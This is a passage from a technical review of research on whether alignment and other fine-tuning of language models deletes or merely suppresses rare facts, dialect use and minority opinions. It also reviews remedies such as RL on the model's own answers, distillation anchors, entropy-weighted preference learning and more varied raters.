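The opposite error is also possible. A model could stop mentioning a small religion but write about a large one in more varied ways, and its diversity score would rise. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect narrowing but can't identify which perspectives have been lost. Sixteen answers are also too few to show much about rare answers. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes unlikely words even rarer, so even the base model was unlikely to produce its least common answers.

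## Is the knowledge deleted or only suppressed?

Most of the knowledge that models stop producing after fine-tuning still seems to be in their weights. In the two cases that researchers have diagnosed most fully, a better prompt or a little retraining brought back at least 90% of the lost answers. Fine-tuning can also do lasting damage to a model's knowledge of individual facts, but this damage is small in realistic tests, and no experiment so far shows that a fact has been completely erased from the weights. These experiments mostly used well-known or invented facts, and training other than alignment. There is much less evidence about rare facts that models stop producing after alignment fine-tuning.

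A developer can restore suppressed knowledge by changing the prompt or the training method, but if the knowledge has been deleted, the developer has to train the model on it again. The text needed for that may be hard to find for a small dialect or a local custom.

### What each test can show

Researchers have several ways to look for a fact that a model no longer gives.

| Test | If the fact turns up | If it doesn't |
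|---|---|---|
| Another prompt, or a few worked examples | The model stored it, unless the prompt gave it away | A different prompt might still work |
| Many samples | The model stored it, unless the answer is easy to guess | Its probability may be too low for that many samples |
| Multiple choice | The model recognises it, or can rule out the other options | The model may have trouble with the format |
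| Reading internal activity | The model holds information that separates right answers from wrong ones | The classifier may be too simple, or look in the wrong place |
| Retraining on other facts of the same kind | The model stored it, since the retraining didn't include it | The retraining may not have restored access |
| Relearning the same fact | If this is faster than learning a new fact, something remained | If it is no faster, deletion becomes likely |

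If a test recovers a fact it did not supply, the fact must have come from the weights. Failing to recover the fact is much weaker evidence of deletion, because it shows only that one method did not work. The lower sampling ceiling in Gemma 3 is a failure of this kind.

Correct multiple-choice answers are the weakest evidence that a model has kept the knowledge. Suppose a model has forgotten which town a composer came from but still associates her with Norway. If only one of the four options is Norwegian, it will pick the right town without remembering it.

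Measuring how quickly a model relearns a lost fact comes closest to a test for deletion. If the model needs two repetitions to relearn the fact and ten to learn a comparable new one, the weights must have kept something. If it needs ten for both, there is little reason to think anything useful remained. Psychologists have measured human memory this way since the 1880s, but researchers have rarely used this method to compare base models with their aligned versions.

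### Right answers in the wrong format

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, applied several of these tests to the same model. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, with example answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. The table shows its scores before and after, in per cent. Exact match counts only answers identical to an accepted one, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

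| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, multiple choice | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| MMLU, non-medical, multiple choice | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 65.0 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA, F1 | 71.0 | 56.6 |
| PopQA, exact match | 19.3 | 11.6 |
| PopQA, F1 | 23.7 | 16.0 |

Multiple-choice scores on MMLU held up, but the model lost about a third of its exact matches on TriviaQA. Because the two benchmarks ask about different things, Chen and colleagues also tested the same trivia facts in both formats. On these facts, exact match fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. In many cases, the first token of the right answer was still the model's top choice, about as often as before.

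The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training but failed afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the fault was the format or length of the answer. For instance, the model might begin correctly and then run on into an explanation, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. The other failures were wrong names, refusals, and correct answers that the scoring rule rejected for other reasons. When the researchers put four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly.

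That 90% includes more than formatting errors. About 232 of the 300 failures were faults of format or length, and the examples recovered 270, so they must have recovered at least 38 of the other 68. Some facts that looked lost may therefore have been recoverable too. If the sample is typical, the unrecovered facts account for about 2% of the questions on the matched test.

This training was for a medical speciality, not alignment, and the example answers taught the model to include explanations. Alignment fine-tuning often does the same, so exact-match scores could also exaggerate how much knowledge is lost there. But formatting is unlikely to explain Gemma 3's lower score after tuning, because the tuned version still scored below the base version when the prompt included example answers.

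The diagnosis also may not extend to obscure facts. The model lost 40% of its exact matches on PopQA, which has more obscure questions, compared with 32% on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues sorted the failures only for TriviaQA, so the larger loss on PopQA might come from bad formatting or from something more serious.

### A changed guess about the task

Kotha and colleagues (2024, cited by Chen and colleagues) had already proposed a general explanation for this kind of failure. A language model infers from a prompt what sort of text should come next, and fine-tuning shifts that inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The model then uses some of its older abilities less often without losing them, and a different prompt can bring them back. For example, a trivia question could call for a name or an explanation. After medical training, a model may more often respond with an explanation,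 even if its knowledge of the name is intact.

This account fits some of the dialect results well. Tuned models write far more African American English when a user asks for it by name, and a base model writes less of the dialect when the prompt merely describes the model as a helpful assistant.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with retraining in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a new model on the birthdays, universities, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, so that they could control exactly what it knew. They then taught it to answer questions about these people. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

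The researchers then took the model at various points in this training, briefly retrained it on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost those facts, it should have scored close to zero. Instead it scored nearly 100% when taken after the first 150 steps, and still 96% when taken at the end of training on the new people. Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. They think the model had kept the facts but lost what it had learned about using them to answer questions.

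The test rules out wholesale deletion, at least in this setting. But the model had learned the original facts almost perfectly, and models rarely learn long-tail facts that well. A weakly stored fact might not survive the same training. The missing 4% could be facts the model lost, or facts that one round of retraining was not enough to bring back.

### How one shift can hide many facts

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a similar collapse and two possible causes. Training on facts about new people might disrupt how the model looks up old facts while leaving those facts mostly intact, or storing the new facts might corrupt the old ones.

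Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, argue that both can happen, at different speeds. They treat a model's memory as a set of keys and values. A key represents the subject of a question, such as a person's birthplace, and the value is the answer. The key for fact *i* is

*k*ᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · *e*ᵢ

where μ is a component that all keys share, *e*ᵢ is specific to the fact, and α sets how much they have in common. Because of the shared component, training on a new fact also changes the model's internal state for every old one. If δ is the average error signal from the new facts, the state *h* of an old fact changes at the rate

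d*h*/d*t* ≈ −αδ

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so training pushes them all in one direction and hardly changes the differences between them.

This hides a fact without deleting it. Suppose a person was born in Lyon, and a model scores Lyon at 5, Lille at 2, and each town in the new data at 1 as the birthplace. If training adds 6 to each new town's score, those towns score 7 and the model gives a wrong answer. But it still ranks Lyon above Lille, and undoing the shift would bring Lyon back to the top.

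In Palit and colleagues' model, continued training partly undoes the shift by itself. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, a large common shift makes them harder to tell apart, so training reduces it and the old facts return. But smaller changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause a slow decline that doesn't reverse.

The researchers tested this on OLMo 2 1B, using facts the model already recalled correctly. They fine-tuned the model on facts about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined, as the theory predicts.

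When Palit and colleagues used real products and their manufacturers instead, the old facts never recovered during training. They then took the change that training had made to each weight matrix and removed the single direction that accounted for most of it. This brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. So even a loss that lasts throughout training can be mostly suppression. The experiment used one small model and trained it on plain statements of fact, so alignment fine-tuning may have different effects.

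### Rare facts that models store but cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues offer the best evidence that strong models store rare facts they fail to give. They ranked facts by the number of visits to the Wikipedia pages they came from, then compared the least-visited fifth with the most-visited fifth. Their figures for Gemini 3 Pro, answering without intermediate reasoning, imply the following:

| Out of 100 facts | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled |
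|---|---|---|---|
| Popular pages | 0.5 | 15 | 84 |
| Rarely visited pages | 5.5 | 35 | 60 |

For facts from the rarely visited pages, failures of recall outnumbered failures of storage by about six to one. Storage failures made up a larger share in small models. Among the 13 models in the study, the smallest Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of all the facts, compared with 23% for the largest Gemma 3, with 27 billion.

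Letting Gemini 3 Pro reason before answering raised its recall of encoded facts by 20 percentage points for the rarely visited pages and 11 for the popular ones. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. This difference suggests that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts they have already encoded, rather than work out or guess the answers.

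None of this shows that post-training causes the difficulty, since a base model might have just as much trouble recalling rare facts. Gemma 3 would be a good model to test because its base versions are public and its tuned versions lost so much recall of areas. If the base version encoded about as many facts as the tuned version but recalled more of them, that would be direct evidence of suppression.

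Gekhman and colleagues found a more extreme gap between what models store and what they output. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet a classifier that used the model's internal activity ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "BMW" near the bottom.

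The same happened on 9% of questions across the three models tested. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also required that the correct answer never appeared, however it was worded, and that the model gave it a probability below 1%.

These numbers may be inflated because the wrong candidates all came from the model's own samples, while the researchers added the true answer by hand if the model had not produced it. The classifier might favour an added answer for some reason other than its truth. Adding plausible wrong answers from outside as well would test this. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning created the gap. The gap varied widely between models, with the classifier's advantage over the best measure based on output probabilities averaging 57% for Gemma 2 and only 14% for Llama 3.

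### What a full post-training run leaves behind

The most direct test of real post-training used texts that a model had seen only once. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with extra documents added. They paired documents of similar length and difficulty and randomly chose which one in each pair the model would see. Their main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, none of which had appeared in the earlier training data.

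They compared this model with the official version, which had trained on the same data apart from the insertions. If *L* is the average log-probability per token that a model gives a document, the trace of having seen it is

trace = [*L*with(inserted) − *L*without(inserted)] − [*L*with(held out) − *L*without(held out)]

The second bracket removes any general improvement on similar documents. The researchers then put both models through the official post-training, with the same data in the same order.

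| | Average trace | Share kept | Trace relative to its spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.71 |
| After SFT | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.65 |
| After DPO | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.58 |
| After RLVR | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.55 |

An average trace of 0.0221 per token makes a 100-token passage about nine times as likely. After post-training, 89% of this average remained, which is good evidence that post-training does not erase what a model learns from rare text.

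The trace rose after DPO, but DPO also made the results for individual documents more scattered. Relative to that scatter, the trace shrank at every stage and ended at 77% of its original strength. The rise is therefore weak evidence that SFT hid part of the trace and DPO uncovered it, even though neither stage favoured one model over the other.

The average may also hide losses in some documents' traces that were offset by gains in others. The correlation between a pair's trace before post-training and at the end was only 0.32. Much of the variation could be noise, however, because the inserted documents also unevenly changed the model's predictions for texts it had never seen.

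Midtraining itself was much more destructive. By the end of that stage, documents that the model saw in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates retained at most 21% of their peak trace. If rare texts generally fade this fast, a base model loses much of what it learned from them before alignment begins.

A fact can leave a strong mark on a model's weights even when the model can no longer answer questions about it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model a series of facts and tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each one. Some facts that the model had learned from repeated statements could no longer be drawn out by any test question, yet their sentences kept, on average, roughly 69% of the log-probability they had gained. For example, a sentence that rose from −40 to −10 when the model learned the fact would later have fallen only to about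 −19. When the model failed to give the right fact, it usually answered with the newest one it had learned.

### Where base and tuned models keep facts

Looking inside the network gives similar results for common facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". As the model processed the false statement, they copied in the internal activity produced by the true one, one location at a time. If the model then moved towards calling the false statement true, that location carried information relevant to the judgement.

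The important locations were nearly the same in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations of at least 0.98 in every set of statements. When the researchers copied activity from one version into the other, activity from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Apparently, the tuned model can still use the base model's way of representing these facts and has also developed new ones.

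This is evidence against a large-scale reorganisation of memory. It is weaker evidence about whether individual facts survive, because Du and colleagues averaged over many statements, and the statements covered cities, number comparisons and simple Spanish vocabulary. A model could lose thousands of obscure facts without changing where it stores common ones, such as the capital of France.

### Partisan differences behind neutral answers

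Political opinions may also survive tuning without appearing in a model's answers. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) recorded the internal activity of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A simple classifier learned to separate Republican from Democratic tweets along one direction in that activity. Given a random tweet from each party, it scores the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time.

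Tam then gave the base and tuned models 84 unfinished sentences, including "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is", and measured where each fell along the same direction. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the tuned one. The base model often took sides, calling abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster. The tuned model described both subjects neutrally.

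The classifier's success shows that the tuned model still distinguishes the language of the two parties, so tuning can't have deleted this knowledge. The comparison with the base model is weaker evidence. Tam warns that the base model's scores along the direction do not necessarily measure partisanship, because the direction comes from the tuned model. Training a second classifier on the base model would show whether tuning had weakened the distinction. Some of the narrowing could also come from the prompts, since the tuned model treated an unfinished sentence as a request to discuss the subject.

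Tam tested only one model, and the split between Democrats and Republicans is the best-documented division in American politics. A model could easily retain knowledge of that split and still lose the arguments of a small movement. Some tuned models are better at estimating how common different views are than at expressing those views in proportion, which is better evidence that minority opinions are suppressed.

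### The case for real deletion

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning does real damage comes from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had reliably known. Accuracy on the test facts reached 93% early in training and fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%. Both training sets taught the same answer format, so formatting can't explain the difference.

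The damage depended on what the new facts were about. In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had realistic names with one or two pieces replaced by code, and others had random codes for names. The table shows results for 10,000 new places, including how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were, before training, to those of real cities.

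| New names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new places, the loss was 39 points for realistic names and no more than 4 for random codes. The model learned the new facts perfectly in both cases, so it had not run out of capacity. New facts seem to interfere with the old ones they resemble. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model slightly more likely to put Milan there too.

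Kaplan and colleagues describe this with a theory much like Palit and colleagues'. If ρ is the overlap between a new subject and an old one, the total interference with the old fact depends on *S*, the sum of ρ² over all the new facts. The chance of forgetting it rises as this ratio falls:

*m* / (η√(*S*/*d*))

Here *m* is the old fact's margin (how far the right answer's score exceeds its nearest rival's), η is the learning rate, and *d* is the size of the model's internal representation. Halving the margin has the same effect as quadrupling the number of new facts.

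This matters for the long tail because a model probably stores rare facts with smaller margins. If so, the theory predicts that fine-tuning will damage them first, even if the new data treat rare and common facts alike. Kaplan and colleagues' main experiments can't confirm this prediction because they tracked only facts that the model had recalled correctly with every prompt tested.

Palit and colleagues' results also suggest that the losses in Kaplan and colleagues' invented-places experiment are better candidates for deletion than the dramatic drop that Zheng and colleagues reversed. A common shift hides old facts when the new answers come from a different part of the vocabulary, but the invented places were in real countries, so the new and old facts shared the same answers. When answers were shared in this way, Palit and colleagues found little sudden collapse and more of the gradual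 decline that comes from changes to individual facts. Removing the common shift barely helped.

Even so, Kaplan and colleagues measured only whether the model answered correctly, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning may have damaged recall without erasing the facts. They did not try to recover the lost answers by retraining. The loss was much smaller when they used ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the same Qwen model's accuracy on known facts was 2.6 percentage points below its starting level and 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs. Developers often use far more data, so the cumulative damage could be larger, but the finished models that Harmon and colleagues tested had kept most of their textbook knowledge.

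There is a good case that fine-tuning can damage stored facts, but only a weak one that ordinary alignment fine-tuning deletes many of them. Rare facts are the most likely exception, since they are probably the easiest to damage and the recovery experiments have mostly left them out.

To test whether tuning deleted or suppressed the lake areas that the tuned Gemma 3 no longer gave, researchers could briefly retrain the model on the areas of some lakes and then ask about others. Reinforcement learning has already drawn out facts that other tuned models failed to give in 128 attempts, so a good recovery would not be surprising. If the model's recall returned to the base version's level, tuning must have suppressed the areas. If it did not, researchers could teach the model the missing areas directly and see whether it learned them faster than areas the base model had never known.

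## How can the loss be avoided or reversed?

Several remedies reduce the loss, but none has fully reversed it. The most promising ones keep the model close to its earlier behaviour during training. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers does this as a side effect, and it damages other abilities far less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. Changes to the training objective or the preference data can restore some variety, but they often reduce accuracy or control. Prompting takes the least effort and sometimes recovers most of what seemed lost, but it works only on knowledge the model can still access.

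### Training on the model's own answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, researchers at Princeton trained four tuned Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time, then tested them on other tasks. The training tasks were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the example answers. For reinforcement learning (RL), the model wrote its own answers and earned a reward for each correct one. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points. "Other tasks" is an average that includes a mathematics test and two safety tests.

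| Trained on | Change in | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, RL | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | That task | +25.2 | +18.4 | +24.2 | +17.0 |
| Instructions | Other tasks | −27.8 | −3.4 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
| General knowledge | That task | +11.1 | +14.6 | +9.4 | +8.4 |
| General knowledge | Other tasks | −38.5 | +0.2 | −14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | That task | +25.5 | +60.4 | +10.4 | +29.2 |
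| Countdown | Other tasks | −36.4 | +0.5 | −29.2 | +0.3 |

SFT taught instruction-following better, but it did more damage elsewhere in every column. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, but the models then scored lower on the trained task. The SFT losses are much larger than those in finished assistants, probably because each model trained on a single narrow task.

One explanation, from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), is that RL can only reinforce answers the model already gives, so it tends to settle on the correct solution closest to the model's existing behaviour. SFT pulls the model towards whatever answers the examples contain, however unlikely the model was to give them.

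Suppose a model solves a problem by a common correct method 20% of the time and by an unusual correct method 5% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the two methods in the same proportion, the model uses the common method 80% of the time and the unusual one 20%. The KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.25), or about 1.4, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If SFT examples all use the unusual method instead, the trained model is also always right, but the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, and the common method has disappeared.

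Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the solution closest to the original model. Real training can fall short because it may never sample an unusual method.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed to train more networks than was practical with language models, so they used a small image network. They trained it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. KL divergence on the digits task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. This counts against an older family of remedies that hold the weights near their original values. In language models, KL divergence explained less of the variation, but still 71%.

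SFT can also avoid forgetting if its examples are close enough to what the model would have said. Training the image network with SFT on the correct labels closest to its existing outputs caused even less forgetting than RL. Few developers could build such a dataset for a real assistant, but they can approximate one by having the model write its own examples.

Both papers attribute the protection to training on the model's own current answers, rather than to other features of RL. In *Retaining by Doing*, removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained on instructions. In one experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the preference method SimPO behaved much like SFT. SimPO learns from pairs of answers prepared in advance, as DPO usually does, so ordinary preference training may not provide the same protection.

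The papers disagree about how far KL divergence explains forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* reports that the link does not always hold, and one of its experiments is hard to reconcile with the theory. The researchers collected correct answers from the model before training and used them for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof implies that, of all distributions that are always correct, the distribution of these answers is the closest to the original model's, yet the model still forgot a great deal. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented the forgetting in two Qwen models. This takes less computation than full RL, which needs new answers at every step.

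Neither paper tested rare facts, dialects or minority opinions, and both started from models that had already been through post-training. Their results mainly concern abilities that the training did not involve. Alignment prompts cover most of what users ask about, and on those prompts RL can still make the model's answers more alike. A developer who uses RL to preserve a model's ability in chemistry may still end up with a model that no longer describes funerals in unusual ways.

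### Using the base model as an anchor

An older remedy is to continue training on pretraining text during post-training. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT and reversed much of the drop in its reading scores. Averaging the weights of different versions of a model is another option that takes little compute, but Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

Chen and colleagues tested a small-scale version of the first remedy, which they call replay, and a new method called Recall-Anchored Distillation (RAD). They used both while fine-tuning models on medical exam questions. Fine-tuning on these questions alone had made the models worse at answering trivia, largely because it changed how they expressed their answers. Both methods added the same 10,000 passages of Wikipedia-style text, from which the researchers had removed passages containing test questions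 or answers.

In replay, the model learns to predict the next token that actually appears in each passage. RAD instead trains it to match the probabilities that the original model gives to every possible next token. If *q*ₜ is the original model's distribution at position *t* and *p*ₜ is the distribution of the model in training, then

loss = SFT loss + α × average of min[KL(*p*ₜ, *q*ₜ), τ]

The number α sets the strength of the anchor, and τ stops a few tokens from dominating the average. Chen and colleagues used α = 1.5 and τ = 5. They trained only a small set of added weights, so they could recover the original model by switching those weights off.

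The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted one.

| | Before | SFT | SFT with replay | SFT with RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 65.0 | 44.0 | 32.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 19.3 | 11.6 | 3.4 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 33.0 | 23.3 | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, PopQA | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, TriviaQA | 30.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
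| Qwen 2.5 3B, PopQA | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

RAD recovered 36% of Llama's loss on TriviaQA and 47% of its loss on PopQA, while replay made both losses worse. RAD barely helped the larger Qwen on TriviaQA. RAD did not reduce Llama's gains on the medical questions. It used almost no extra memory and added at most about 1.4 hours of training.

The difference between RAD and replay makes sense for rare knowledge. If a passage says that a composer was born in Bergen, replay makes Bergen more likely and every other town less likely, whereas RAD preserves the original model's probabilities for all continuations. Some of replay's harm may also come from style, because encyclopaedic text could teach a model to keep writing when the test calls for only a name.

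Mixing in pretraining data may still work in other settings, even though replay failed here. OpenAI mixed pretraining data into RLHF and measured different abilities, and the 10,000 passages replayed here are a tiny sample of a pretraining set.

RAD's loss function only weakly penalizes a model for suppressing rare continuations. Suppose the original model gives two continuations probabilities of 98% and 2%, and fine-tuning cuts the rarer one to 0.02%. The KL term that Chen and colleagues use is then only 0.019. In the opposite direction, with the original model's probabilities as the weights, the divergence would be 0.073, nearly four times as large. When they tried that direction, Llama's PopQA score rose from 15.2% to 16.7%. But setting τ to either 2.5 or 10 raised the score by about as much, so the gain may be noise.

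Chen and colleagues tested RAD on medical training rather than alignment. For the two Qwen models, they used an already instruction-tuned version as the anchor, so RAD could not protect anything that the earlier tuning had weakened. An alignment developer would have to anchor to the base model instead, and would want to do so selectively, because alignment is meant to change some of the base model's habits. One way to be selective is through the choice of text. Wikipedia passages mostly protect encyclopaedic knowledge, but a developer could add folk tales, dialect writing or the publications of small political movements.

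### Rewarding variety separately

The KL penalty in preference training does two jobs. It is the difference between a cross-entropy and an entropy:

KL(π, π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

The entropy H(π) is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy H(π, π₀) is high when it gives answers that were unlikely before training. Ordinary RLHF and DPO apply the same weight, β, to both. Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy its own weight, α, so training tries to maximise

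J = Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀)

The best result is then

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

When α equals β, this is the ordinary optimum. Raising α while keeping β fixed makes the model's answers more varied. Suppose the model was equally likely to give either of two answers before fine-tuning, 80% of raters prefer one of them, and β is 0.1. When α is also 0.1, the model gives the minority's answer about once in a million replies. When α is 0.2, it does so about once in a thousand. When α is 1, it does so one time in five, which matches the minority's share of raters.

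A higher α also makes rare answers more likely when they are as good as the common ones. At α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent on the old probabilities is one half, which turns a 90:10 split between two equally good answers into 75:25. Typicality bias does the opposite by raising the exponent above one. But a higher α also makes rare bad answers more likely, and Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when α was too high.

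They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in this way and tested it on mathematics problems. Problems counted as "hard" if a related model needed more than 64 attempts to solve them. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. The middle column is for ordinary DPO with a slightly higher sampling temperature, and the last column is for Soft Preference Learning with α at 1.1 times β.

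| | DPO | DPO, higher temperature | Soft Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 |
| Medium, 1 attempt | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Hard, 1 attempt | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Easy, 128 attempts | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

Soft Preference Learning helps someone who can make many attempts at a hard problem and check each one, but hurts someone who asks an easy question once. Its advantage over simpler techniques is uncertain. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top choice, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard problems in the more difficult MATH set.

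The setting in the table, α = 0.11, would do very little to preserve minority opinions. The minority's answer in the earlier example would still appear only about once in 300,000 replies.

With α at twice β, the model's answers to 60 political statements varied more than they did under ordinary DPO. DPO at a temperature of 1.4 produced a similar spread, but some of its replies turned into gibberish. Slocum and colleagues did not compare the spread with real public opinion, so the more varied answers may not have been more representative. Coherent answers can also be unreliable. In one reply, the model quoted the philosopher Frantz Fanon and gave a page number, but the quotation looks invented.

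### Adding dialect to the preference data

Preference data contain very little dialect, so an obvious remedy is to add some. Kou and colleagues tried this by repeating the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B with extra pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in standard English and the other, labelled as better, was in African American English (AAE) or Singlish.

Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 preference pairs had no detectable effect on features absent from those pairs. The model matched its users more only with 60,000 added pairs, a third of all the preference data. At that level, it also began to use dialect with people who wrote in standard English. In one of the four training runs, its Singlish replies had more than nine times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages.

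The researchers then designed *calibrated accommodation pairs*, which teach the model when to hold back. They took the model's own standard reply and wrote two dialect versions of it, one with about as many dialect features as the user's message and one with features in every sentence. The training data had three kinds of preference:

- For a dialect user, the matched version is better than the standard reply.
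- For a dialect user, the matched version is better than the exaggerated one.
- For a standard English user, the standard reply is better than the exaggerated one.

These pairs also made up a third of the data. The table compares them with plain dialect pairs and with a control that added only standard English. The "Matching" column gives the convergence ratio for dialect features absent from the added pairs. The other columns give the number of dialect features per 100 words.

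| | Matching | Replies to standard English users | Replies after a request for standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Plain pairs | 0.045 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Calibrated pairs | 0.176 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

Calibrated pairs increased dialect matching without putting dialect into replies to standard English users or measurably reducing instruction-following. Matching also increased for Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which were not in the added pairs. This matters because a developer could not give a third of the preference data to every dialect.

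The larger increase in matching is not clearly due to calibration. Training on plain pairs built with the newer procedure increased matching slightly more, but the resulting Singlish replies used the trained features about ten times as densely as users did. Calibration mainly keeps the model from overusing dialect features. The gain in matching more than tripled without the pairs that penalised exaggeration, but the model then used over seven dialect features per 100 words even when asked for standard English.

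The method is not yet ready for use. It failed three of the five criteria that Kou and colleagues set in advance. The trained features were only 17% as dense in AAE replies as in users' messages, the model did not follow changes in a user's density closely enough, and it kept using some dialect when asked not to. On Qwen3 8B, the method raised matching by only 0.017.

Training on calibrated pairs also teaches the model a new behavior rather than simply restoring lost knowledge, since the OLMo 2 1B base model hardly matched AAE either. Even if developers can produce this behavior, AAE speakers may not want it.

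### Asking more varied raters

Developers could also recruit a more varied group of raters and keep their disagreements in the data. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases.

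The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. The table shows how much each method reduced the toxicity of the models' answers.

| How they combined the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged them | 0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Picked one rater | 0.146 |
| Used only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

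Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it weakens alignment. But averaging the ratings, which also erases disagreement between raters, worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit seems to come from using how strongly everyone felt, rather than from preserving minority views as such. The unanimous set was also much smaller than the others, which could explain part of its poor result.

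The raters' identity made a smaller difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. So preference training can pass on a group's judgments, but these scores are weak evidence of whether a model still voices the group's opinions.

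More varied raters change which answers have a majority, but preference training would still amplify that majority. A method such as Soft Preference Learning changes how strongly training favors the majority's answers. A developer who wanted to keep minority views would probably need both.

### What prompts can recover

People who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt, and the simplest way is to add worked examples. These brought back most of the lost trivia answers that Chen and colleagues sampled from their medical model, so they are worth trying before a method like RAD. However, they did not restore tuned Gemma 3's recall.

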